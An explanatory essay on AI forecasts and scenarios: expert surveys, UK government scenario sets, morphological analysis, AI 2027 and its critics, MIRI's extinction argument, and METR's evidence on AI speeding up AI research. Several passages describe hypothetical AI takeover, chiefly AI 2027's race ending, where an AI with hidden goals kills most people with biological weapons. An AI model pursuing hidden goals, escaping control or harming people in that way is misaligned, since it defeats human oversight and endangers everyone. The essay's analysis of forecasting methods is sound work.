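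In mathematics, AI has already progressed beyond the slow scenario. The median expert on LEAP's panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found within days. That speed fits the rapid scenario, but the cost may not, since thousands of agents working for days probably cost more than a mathematician's pay for the same time.

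Other sciences have seen nothing like the personalized cancer cures in the rapid scenario, and robots are much further behind. Robotaxis carry passengers in a growing number of cities but can't yet go everywhere a human driver can. Panelists voting today would each have to decide how to rate AI that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at physical tasks, because the survey's instructions don't specify how to weigh the two. The weakness at physical tasks matters to the economy because a great deal of work is physical.

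Experts have underestimated AI before. In another LEAP survey, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that results since then suggest a substantial underestimate. This is a good reason to raise the 14% probability of rapid progress, but a much weaker reason to raise the growth forecast.

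People can even agree about AI's next test scores and still disagree about nearly everything after that. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI's 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. Someone may expect rapid gains on tests and still think human-level AI is decades away because she doubts that the tests measure what matters.

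### When human-level AI will come, and how good or bad it would be

The research group AI Impacts also asks about timing and consequences separately, but it surveys AI researchers and asks about much more than the economy. It asks some researchers when there will be *high-level machine intelligence*, which it defines as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when *full automation of labor* will be possible, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

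In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for the first milestone and in 2116 for the second. A 69-year gap between milestones that sound almost the same suggests that many researchers don't have firm dates in mind, and that a scenario writer could find support for either date by choosing the wording.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey, of 1,580 researchers, in December 2024 and published it in 2026. The median researcher gave a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, up from 5% in 2023, according to Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online guide to AI forecasts. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump that far when only a modest share change their answers.

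The question about outcomes in these surveys includes the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, so the 10% is a conditional forecast with no deadline. Growing confidence that such AI will be built therefore can't explain why the figure doubled. An earlier expected date might, if researchers think that less time to prepare makes the AI more dangerous. Because the danger may depend on when the AI arrives, multiplying the 10% by the chance that it arrives before 2050 doesn't give the risk by 2050. That calculation would need a separate estimate of how dangerous the AI would be if it came that soon.

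## Government scenario sets for 2030

Unlike the economists and AI researchers in those surveys, civil servants who write scenarios usually don't give numerical forecasts. *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published in June 2026, describes five futures that departments can use to test their policies. Estimating the likelihood of each was outside the project's scope.

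GO-Science distinguishes the futures by six critical uncertainties, each with a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the best AI | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution among companies, countries and users | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
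| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The scales run between the extremes that GO-Science considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than in mid-2026. A high score can be good or bad. A 5 for security means that AI stays under human control, while a 5 for labour displacement means that it mostly replaces workers.

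### Impact against uncertainty

Planners often choose critical uncertainties by plotting each factor's impact against its uncertainty. They drop factors with little impact and include the consequential but predictable ones in every scenario. In all five British futures, for instance, AI outperforms experts at software engineering, and the United States and China remain rivals. The scenarios differ in the factors that are both consequential and uncertain.

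For a yes-or-no factor, the formula from the conditional trees study, p(1 − p)d², also combines uncertainty and impact. The uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the factor's probability, and the impact is d, the gap between the outcomes with and without the factor. Uncertainty peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and is only about 0.01 when p is 1%, so a factor with a 1% chance needs about five times the impact to score as high as one with a 50% chance.

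A planner who reads the two axes separately may overlook such a factor, however large its impact. Because it almost certainly won't happen, it counts as "predictable", and every scenario will leave it out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that people tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic, although a very severe one can be as worrying as a likely one. As a partial remedy, GO-Science suggests also testing plans against "shocks", including events that nobody expects, such as worldwide support for common AI safety standards.

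### From settings to consequences

In Transformation Economy, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks from 2029. Two American companies hold nearly the whole market. Businesses adopt AI quickly because an AI worker costs far less than a person and because those that hesitate lose ground to newer firms built around AI. Most firms use AI to replace staff. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and unemployment rises to recession levels. The resulting fall in spending cancels out almost all the growth that AI would otherwise have brought. Much of the profit goes abroad, and the government collects less tax just as it has to spend more on welfare.

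Augmented Growth has the same capability score and an almost identical description of AI, but unemployment stays stable and wages grow faster than they have since the 2000s. Laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep humans involved in most tasks, and most firms use AI to produce more. A policymaker can compare the two scenarios to see how much employment and wages depend on how employers use AI of a given ability. The economists in the 2026 survey disagreed about much the same question.

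The step from layoffs to weak growth is less well supported. In Take-Off, AI displaces even more workers, but the economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, because companies invest heavily and the rich buy more luxuries. GO-Science doesn't explain why investment and luxury spending couldn't also raise growth in Transformation Economy. Profits leave the UK in that scenario, but Americans control the best AI in Take-Off too. The result for growth therefore depends on a premise about who spends the gains from AI, which none of the six scales covers.

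All five scenarios stipulate no new policy from the UK government, so that departments can add their own and see what difference it makes. GO-Science said of its earlier scenarios, which followed the same rule, that it was "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. The rule doesn't apply to other governments. In Take-Off, for example, the leading American AI companies join a public-private partnership that controls access to the best systems.

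The rule is also hard to follow. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes intelligence allies, including the UK, help to establish international safety standards. A department that used this scenario to test British support for such standards would be adding a policy that the scenario already includes.

### What changed from the 2023 set

GO-Science developed the first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025 as *AI 2030 Scenarios*. It worked quickly, with advice from more than 70 experts, to have material ready for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023. The team considered only the two extremes of each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

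For 2026, GO-Science rewrote all the narratives because AI, investment and geopolitics had changed so much. It cited METR's finding that the best AI succeeded about half the time on 4-minute software tasks in March 2024 and on 12-hour tasks in February 2026. GO-Science kept the old uncertainties with small changes. The most useful change was to separate labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI and how it affects their jobs are different questions.

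GO-Science also added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. The 2023 set deliberately had no largely favourable scenario, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action, which the scenarios excluded. When researchers showed that set to members of the public, they found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits, as might be expected with five scenarios chosen to be challenging.

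The 2026 set lost two useful combinations, one of which was high capability with low use. One 2023 scenario scored 5 for capability but only 2 for use. In the 2026 set, every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption. GO-Science acknowledges that very capable AI might spread slowly, and many economists in the 2026 survey expected slow adoption, but the set has no scenario that a department could use to prepare for it.

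Another 2023 scenario scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. Now the only scenario that scores 5 for capability, Take-Off, scores 1 for security. If a plan fails in Take-Off, the department can't easily tell whether it failed because AI was so capable or because nobody could control it.

### Morphological analysis

Cutting 32 combinations to 13 is a small example of *morphological analysis*. Planners list the parameters of a problem and the values each could take, discard combinations whose values are inconsistent, and choose a few contrasting ones from the rest. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Checking them at one minute each would take more than 18 years of continuous work.

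Planners therefore check pairs of values. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair of parameters has 25 pairs of values, so there are 1,125 to check. At a minute each, this takes about 19 hours. Each impossible pair rules out 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, used this method for the five scenarios it published in July 2025. CFG began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. It dropped job loss because it thought this depended largely on how autonomous AI became. GO-Science instead gave labour displacement its own scale. That seems wiser, because employment forecasts differ widely even among people who assume the same progress in AI.

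Each of CFG's nine parameters is a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. Three of its rules are enough to remove about half of them:

| Discarded combination | Reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China both launch huge projects to win an AI race, but AI can't greatly speed up AI research | Without such rapid gains, AI wouldn't become a national security priority | 384 |
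| One developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the best US developer is less than a year ahead of China's, and there is no international safety agreement | An American front-runner would be at least a year ahead of China too | 336 |
| Powerful AI models are free to download, and no large-scale misuse follows | Plausible, but less relevant to policy | 252 |

Only the second rule comes close to removing a contradiction, and it assumes the front-runner isn't Chinese. The first is a judgement about likelihood that others could dispute. In GO-Science's Open Frontier, for example, AI progress slows, but the US and China still lead rival blocs and cyberattacks are frequent. The third rule removes futures that CFG doesn't consider unlikely. Because planners discard some combinations for reasons other than likelihood, the share of grim scenarios in a set doesn't show how likely a grim future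 is.

CFG grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories and revised them with the help of 20 experts. The final five scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. In Plateau, a fictional company called FrontierAI bets on a training run with five times the computing power used for any public model. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, investors lose interest, and people get used to cheap, useful AI. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove the safeguards from the rival's model.

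The experts' comments also changed Arms Race. CFG had first assumed that an AI race between governments would lead to acute conflict. Some experts thought a long, tense rivalry without a war was equally worth considering, so CFG wrote an ending for each. These experts had noticed that CFG was treating one possible consequence of the race as part of the premise.

### Rating likelihood and impact separately

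In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Kilian, Ventura and Bailey also used morphological analysis, but they surveyed people about each value before building their scenarios. They list 46 values in their table but give the number as 47 in the text. They looked for respondents in AI companies, universities, government and online forums about AI risk. For each value, 79 people rated how likely it was, and 42 rated the impact it would have on society and security. Kilian and colleagues suggest that fewer people answered the impact questions because these required more speculation.

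| Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| The US, Europe or a close ally develops advanced AI first | 78 | 20 |
| Giving AI the right goals remains the main unsolved safety problem | 74 | 70 |
| Countries enter an AI arms race | 67 | 86 |
| AI systems that seek power are the main danger | 65 | 84 |
| AI goes from human level to superintelligence within days | 45 | 88 |
| Advanced AI arrives within 20 years | 42 | 78 |
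| Companies and governments cooperate | 37 | 13 |

Average ratings of likelihood and impact are only weakly correlated across all 46 conditions (about 0.16). Respondents rated impact by how far each condition would increase or decrease safety and stability, so cooperation's low score of 13 means they expected it to make the world safer. Kilian and colleagues list it among the conditions with the lowest impact, yet it may be one of the most consequential.

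The likelihood ratings can't be used as probabilities in the law of total probability, because respondents rated each value separately. The ratings for the three periods in which advanced AI might arrive were 42%, 66% and 43%, which add up to 151%.

Kilian and colleagues also averaged the ratings when they combined values. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 51% and a competitive, fairly quick takeoff had 55%, so they gave the pair 53%. But the chance of both can't exceed 51%, and it would be only 28% if the two were independent. The averages may help sort futures into groups, which was their purpose, but they make combinations look far too likely.

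This sorting produced four scenarios, including Emergence, in which an Asian power develops superintelligence during an arms race. The 2022 study rated it the least likely of the four and the highest in impact. The study's 42% probability of advanced AI within 20 years now looks too low, but that is no reason to change the impact rating of 78.

### Forecasts on the way to four scenarios

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, held a two-day workshop for about 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists. The organisers first wrote four scenarios for 2030:

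- Society decides to halt AI at roughly the level of GPT-5 and enforces the limit.
- An international body controls the only superintelligence.
- People gradually hand decisions to many competing AI systems, and life gets worse without anyone understanding why.
- One company's AI rapidly improves itself, and humanity dies out.

The participants looked for developments that would lead towards each scenario, and for policies that might affect them. They estimated the probability of these developments and policies, but not of the four scenarios. Some of these estimates still limit how likely a scenario can be. The median forecast was a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, so the chance of extinction by then can be no higher.

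One of the policies would stop AI agents from using the models they run on to improve their own software. Participants gave it a 7% chance of adoption by 2027. They put the chance of such self-improvement at 67% with the policy and 90% without it, or 88.4% overall when weighted by the chance of adoption. If campaigners could raise the policy's chance of adoption from 7% to 17%, the overall chance of self-improvement would fall by 2.3 percentage points, assuming the policy caused the difference between 67% and 90%. They could compare that reduction with the cost of the campaign.

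On average, only five or six people answered each question, so these numbers are rough. They also depend on how the questions were worded. Participants gave an 80% chance of a "moderate" AI catastrophe by 2030, but the definition covers any disaster that leads even one head of state, cabinet member or similar official from one of five major powers to express concern publicly. Events much less alarming than the name suggests could qualify.

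### Should scenario sets include probabilities?

Planners have long worried that readers will prepare only for the most likely future, and that worry applies to civil servants too. GO-Science's scenarios also overlap. The real future could combine parts of several or start as one and turn into another, so a percentage for each would have no clear meaning.

But readers pick favourites even without percentages, as Millett found. GO-Science includes a case study from the Department of Health and Social Care, which assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the three scenarios with a capability score of 3 or more. This excluded Slow Burn, in which public opposition discourages some uses of AI in health care. A health service about to spend heavily on AI would have good reason to study that scenario.

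GO-Science also implies some odds without giving figures. It expects a few companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI, which makes Open Frontier, with its score of 5 for distribution, look unlikely. Without figures, nobody can update these odds. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI still can't make breakthroughs on its own in 2030. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem three months after the scenarios came out, so both already look out of date in mathematics. Someone who had given the two scenarios a combined 40% would now have a reason to lower it.

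Governments can judge a policy that helps in every scenario without knowing how likely each scenario is. The 2023 set lists better AI skills, less biased AI and closer international collaboration as choices that governments are unlikely to regret. The odds matter when a policy helps in one scenario and wastes money in the others. In an invented example, a retraining programme costs £2 billion and would save £10 billion if AI caused mass unemployment, but nothing otherwise. On average, it pays for itself only if the chance of mass unemployment is above 20%.

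A minister needs some estimate of that chance to decide whether to fund the programme, but it doesn't have to be precise. If forecasters' estimates ranged from 30% to 60%, she could go ahead while they continued to argue. If they ranged from 5% to 40%, it would be worth paying for more research first.

The overlap between scenarios wouldn't matter, because she would be asking only about unemployment and not about Transformation Economy as a whole. The Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit, did something similar when it published two scenarios for 2035 and worked with Metaculus on forecasting questions about the scenarios' key milestones. Departments could keep GO-Science's five stories and ask forecasters about the few premises that their most expensive policies depend on.

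## AI 2027: the most plausible next step, repeated

GO-Science wrote five futures for 2030 and didn't present any of them as the likely one. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, instead tells a single story that its writers called their best guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Millions of people have read it.

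The writers worked forwards from the present a few months at a time, choosing the most plausible next step, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, with help from role-playing exercises and expert comments. *AI 2027* warns that its forecast is much less well grounded after 2026, when AI begins to speed up AI research.

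In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to improve its own AI. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI, and in January 2027 three times as fast. China steals its best model a month later. Late in 2027 there are signs that OpenBrain's newest AI has goals of its own, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, it pauses to make its AI's reasoning understandable to people. The AI Futures Project's *Our first project* describes this ending as utopia, "sort of". The writers finished the race ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome, so only the race ending came from repeatedly choosing the most plausible next step.

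### The likeliest steps make an unlikely story

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a story has 12 steps, each with three possible continuations. Their chances are 60%, 25% and 15%, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. If the writers always choose the most likely continuation, the chance that all 12 choices turn out right is 0.6^12, or about 0.2%. This story is still more likely than any of the other 531,440 possible stories. Changing one step to the second most likely continuation lowers the chance to about 0.09%.

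The writers can therefore call the story their best guess and still be almost certain that part of it will turn out to be wrong. Multiplying the probabilities of its steps gives 0.2%, which is the chance of this particular story. The chance of its ending may be higher, because many other stories may end the same way. Carlsmith, by contrast, multiplied the probabilities of his six premises to estimate the chance of an outcome.

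Choosing the most likely step each time doesn't guarantee the most likely story. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Congress leaves AI companies alone, after which three outcomes are equally likely. Each of those stories has a 20% chance. If Congress regulates the companies instead (a 40% chance), there is a 90% chance that they comply, so that story has a 36% chance. A writer who always takes the most likely next step will never reach it.

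### Why the story runs ahead of the writers' forecasts

The method also leaves out delays. Suppose building superintelligence takes six stages. Each has a 70% chance of taking 4 months and a 30% chance of taking 12, independently of the others.

| Delayed stages | Chance | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 24 months |
| One | 30.3% | 32 months |
| Two | 32.4% | 40 months |
| Three or more | 25.6% | 48 months or longer |

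At every stage, a delay is less likely than not, so a story that always takes the most likely next step has no delays and ends after 24 months, in April 2027 if we count from April 2025. But the median is 40 months, which is August 2028. The story without delays is still the most likely single story, because any particular pair of delays, with the other four stages on time, has only a 2.2% chance.

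*Thoughts on AI 2027*, one researcher's view from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this point with the examples of chip tariffs, a war over Taiwan and strict new laws. Each is unlikely in any given month, but something of the kind will probably happen, and bad luck can slow AI down more than good luck can speed it up. Adding one such event would make the story more realistically messy, but less likely to match what happens.

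The team set AGI in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when the project began. By the time they published, further modelling and new evidence had moved his median to 2028, though he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year. Rewriting the scenario to happen a year later would have taken a lot of work without changing its lessons, so they kept the date and explained it in a footnote. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland expected AGI later than Kokotajlo did.

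The writers were open about this, but few readers study footnotes, and a year in a title looks like a prediction of that year. The speed of the story's last stage is uncertain too. During 2027 in the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at every task. The writers called this pace roughly their median guess, but thought the change could plausibly happen five times faster, or five times slower, which would take five years instead of one.

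### What detail does to a reader's judgement

Added detail can make a story seem more likely than it is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

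Experienced forecasters can also judge a detailed scenario more likely than one of its parts. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The typical estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the suspension, and the first group probably hadn't thought of one as good.

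People make this mistake less often when they are asked for counts instead of percentages. In a question about heart attacks and age, 65% of respondents made it when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly imagine 100 futures, count how many include China stealing an AI model, and then count how many of those also include an AI takeover.

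Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes a related problem with scenario exercises. Tetlock asked experts to work through detailed scenarios of several futures, including ones in which Quebec left Canada. Afterwards, they gave higher probabilities to many of these futures, and their totals came to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas and who otherwise tended to forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. The foxes' open-mindedness seems to have made each scenario easier for them to believe.

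In an invented example, someone gives three futures probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. After a day spent on scenarios, they raise these to 50%, 45% and 30%, which add up to 125%. Dividing each by 1.25 gives 40%, 36% and 24%, almost the same as before the exercise. A reader who studies only *AI 2027* can't make this correction, because they have no other inflated probabilities to add to the first.

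*AI 2027* accepts part of this drawback. Its introduction explains that the scenario is concrete because claims about the future are often too vague, "even though this means depicting one of many possible futures". That is a good reason, since nobody can grade a vague forecast. A detailed story may also reveal a mechanism that the reader had overlooked, which is a sound reason to think its outcome more likely. But the outcome must be at least as likely as the story, so someone who finishes *AI 2027* more confident in the whole story than in an AI takeover by any route has made the same mistake as the analysts.

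### Attacking the premise

Critics of *AI 2027* have mostly doubted its dates. The most thorough of them, a computational physicist who writes as Titotal, took apart the model behind the forecast of a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One version of the model uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) that AI can complete with a given success rate, here 80%. It starts at 15 minutes and at first doubles every 4.5 months. In the version Titotal criticized most, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

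4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Changing that value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds moved the simulations' median date for a superhuman coder to 2035, but the most common date was still 2026. Titotal also objected that the forecasters had offered little evidence for the 10% figure and had treated it as certain.

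Lifland checked the critique for errors before it appeared, agreed with some of it and promised several changes, though he still disagreed about method. According to Kokotajlo, the team wrote the scenario and the models side by side, and used the timeline model mostly to check that their dates were sensible. That protects the scenario from mistakes in the model, but it also means the model provides little independent support for the scenario.

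According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo now thinks time horizons are growing faster than exponentially, though METR's tests have become too easy to measure the best models well. Even if he is right, this wouldn't confirm the model's particular curve, because a year or two of accelerating growth fits many curves, including some that never reach infinity.

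If Titotal's critique is entirely right, the superhuman coder may arrive much later than 2027, but the critique doesn't address what such an AI would do.

### Granting the premise and attacking the consequences

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, did the reverse. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects slower progress than the scenario describes, but he set that aside and argued that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet in the same story, people can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, a combination Drexler would call incoherent.

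Buterin considered defences against the biological attack in the race ending. He estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid detection of infections by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. One person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so these measures would reduce that number to about 0.8 and outbreaks would die out. He also expects developers with good AI to find the flaws in their software before they release it, and he wants people to have AI advisers that work only for them, to protect against persuasion.

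He doesn't expect an easy victory for humans. An AI that is already powerful may be unwilling to risk its position on an attack that could partly fail, so even imperfect defences could deter it. His estimate for disease is optimistic, because it assumes that nearly everyone uses all three defences and that the AI doesn't design a germ to get around them. The attack in the story also starts in many cities at once and doesn't have to spread as far as a natural epidemic.

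A stronger reply is that, in the scenario, the American and Chinese governments have handed much of their decision-making to AI by 2030, and the same AI that plans the attack has a large part in running the defences. Buterin anticipated this and listed three conditions for his argument: the AI doesn't control every local security force, can't hack all of them at once, and doesn't control what people read and believe. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a strong rival AI exists and whom it serves.

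The size of the leader's advantage also matters. Buterin expects the second-strongest AI to be good enough to protect people. But if AI made research 50 times faster, a two-month lead would be equivalent to more than eight years of research at the old speed. Buterin's view is therefore more plausible than AI 2027's if progress is gradual, but less plausible if it is explosive. He says his arguments grow stronger the longer superintelligence takes, so the premise he set aside affects how convincing his conclusion is.

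### Many paths, one ending

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI conclude that nearly every path AI might take ends in human extinction. They therefore think the ending is predictable, though they expect every guess about the exact path to be wrong. AI might improve after a sudden breakthrough, stall for a decade first, or advance so gradually that nobody notices the day AI systems become able to take over. They also tell a story, about an AI called Sable, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it. In an online supplement, *Why did you pick this setup?*, they explain that they chose it because it was plausible and easy to write.

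The argument is logically valid. If there are 1,000 equally likely paths and 950 of them end in extinction, the chance of extinction is 95%, although each path has only a 0.1% chance. Criticizing a detail of Sable's story would remove only one of those 950 paths. The conjunction fallacy is no objection either, because the claim is only about the ending.

But many things must be true for so many paths to lead to the same outcome. Suppose humanity has five independent chances to escape: AI progress stops short of superintelligence, governments ban it, researchers learn to align it, people contain it, or defenders defeat it. If each has a 20% chance of working, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or 33%. That is alarming, but too low to predict failure with confidence. For the chance to be 95%, each escape could have only about a 1% chance of working.

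Alternatively, the escapes could fail together for a common reason. This is closer to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that nobody can reliably choose an AI's goals with today's methods, and that a superintelligence would overpower anything people did to stop it. If both are true, attempts to align, contain or defeat it all fail. The supplement says that optimistic stories usually make the AI too easy to align or too weak. Buterin objects to the claim that a superintelligence would overpower any resistance, since he thinks people can still influence how easily the leading AI could defeat everyone else.

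More stories can't settle the matter, though Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that ten or a hundred might be more persuasive than one. A hundred stories written only by people who expect ruin, or only by optimists, wouldn't be a fair sample of the future. As Yudkowsky and Soares say themselves, their case has to rest on the general arguments about goals and power.

Kokotajlo's forecast of the ending depends on the path, which it shouldn't if the path didn't matter. He is much less worried about superintelligence that arrives after 2030 than before. MIRI's researcher agrees with him, and thinks humanity would probably be safe if it reached 2050 without handing the planet over to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept some of this, because the "if" in their title leaves room for a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. Their claim is strongest for superintelligence built soon with something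 like current methods, and weaker as a claim about all possible futures.

### Grading the first year

Kokotajlo's 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like* was a shorter story of this kind. It described each year up to 2026, and Alexander judged that he got nearly all of it right. Two of the errors that Astral Codex Ten lists were events that came sooner than he expected: American limits on chip exports to China and AI's first wins against people at the board game Diplomacy. The record is impressive, but it comes from one story, which became famous because it did well.

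In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates how fast each measure moved as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. The overall result was about 65%.

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
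| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Its lead over US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The score on SWE-bench Verified started at 72% and rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, but AI sped up research less than predicted. The team had overestimated how useful AI already was in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them.

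The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The team averaged over categories because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Coding time horizons grew at 66% of the pace in the graph published with the scenario, but at 104% of the pace in a version that corrected an error in that graph. The team graded its own work, and several of the qualitative predictions it marked as correct were easy. It admitted this about one that had already come true on publication day.

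Applying the score to the scenario's timeline gives later dates. *AI 2027* came out 21 months before January 2027, when its takeoff begins. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff begins in December 2027, and its end moves from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These dates assume that the world is following the scenario's path at a different speed. The narrow gap between the leading companies affects more than timing, because a close race gives each company less time to pause and makes it more likely that a rival AI exists, which Buterin's argument requires.

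The team's expected dates became later over 2025, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reported earlier ones. Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo and Lifland's reasons included faster growth in time horizons and the ability of Claude Opus 4.6. 80,000 Hours reported that by the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automation of *all* AI research was the end of 2028.

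### METR's evidence on AI speeding up AI research

The rest of *AI 2027* depends most on the step in which AI greatly speeds up AI research. METR looked for this speedup at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, over eleven weeks between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

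The main evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the data. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

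These numbers need converting before anyone can compare them with the scenario. Its multiplier covers only better algorithms, which the writers thought made up about half of AI progress, while METR measured progress as a whole. If the other half continues at its old speed, then

overall speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × speed of algorithmic progress

For overall progress to double, algorithms must improve three times as fast. If AI causes only 80% of the acceleration, AI alone raises the overall speed to 1.8, and the multiplier due to AI is 2.6. The scenario's multiplier is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so on this estimate Anthropic was already ahead of the scenario in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also puts the real pace several months ahead. But the lower figure of 1.4 gives a multiplier of only about 1.6, which is slightly behind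 the scenario. The evidence favours a large acceleration but doesn't show exactly where it falls on the scenario's timeline.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more, perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. In her simple model, progress on algorithms depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the computing power grows no faster than before, making progress 3 times as fast takes 3², or 9, times as much work. Easy ideas also run out sooner at that speed, which raises the figure further. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about 12 times, but this is weak support, because the programmers in METR's earlier trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

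Many specialists had expected much less. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The team had graded research speed as behind schedule, but nine months later it was one of the best-supported parts of the scenario.

### Which parts of the story remain untested

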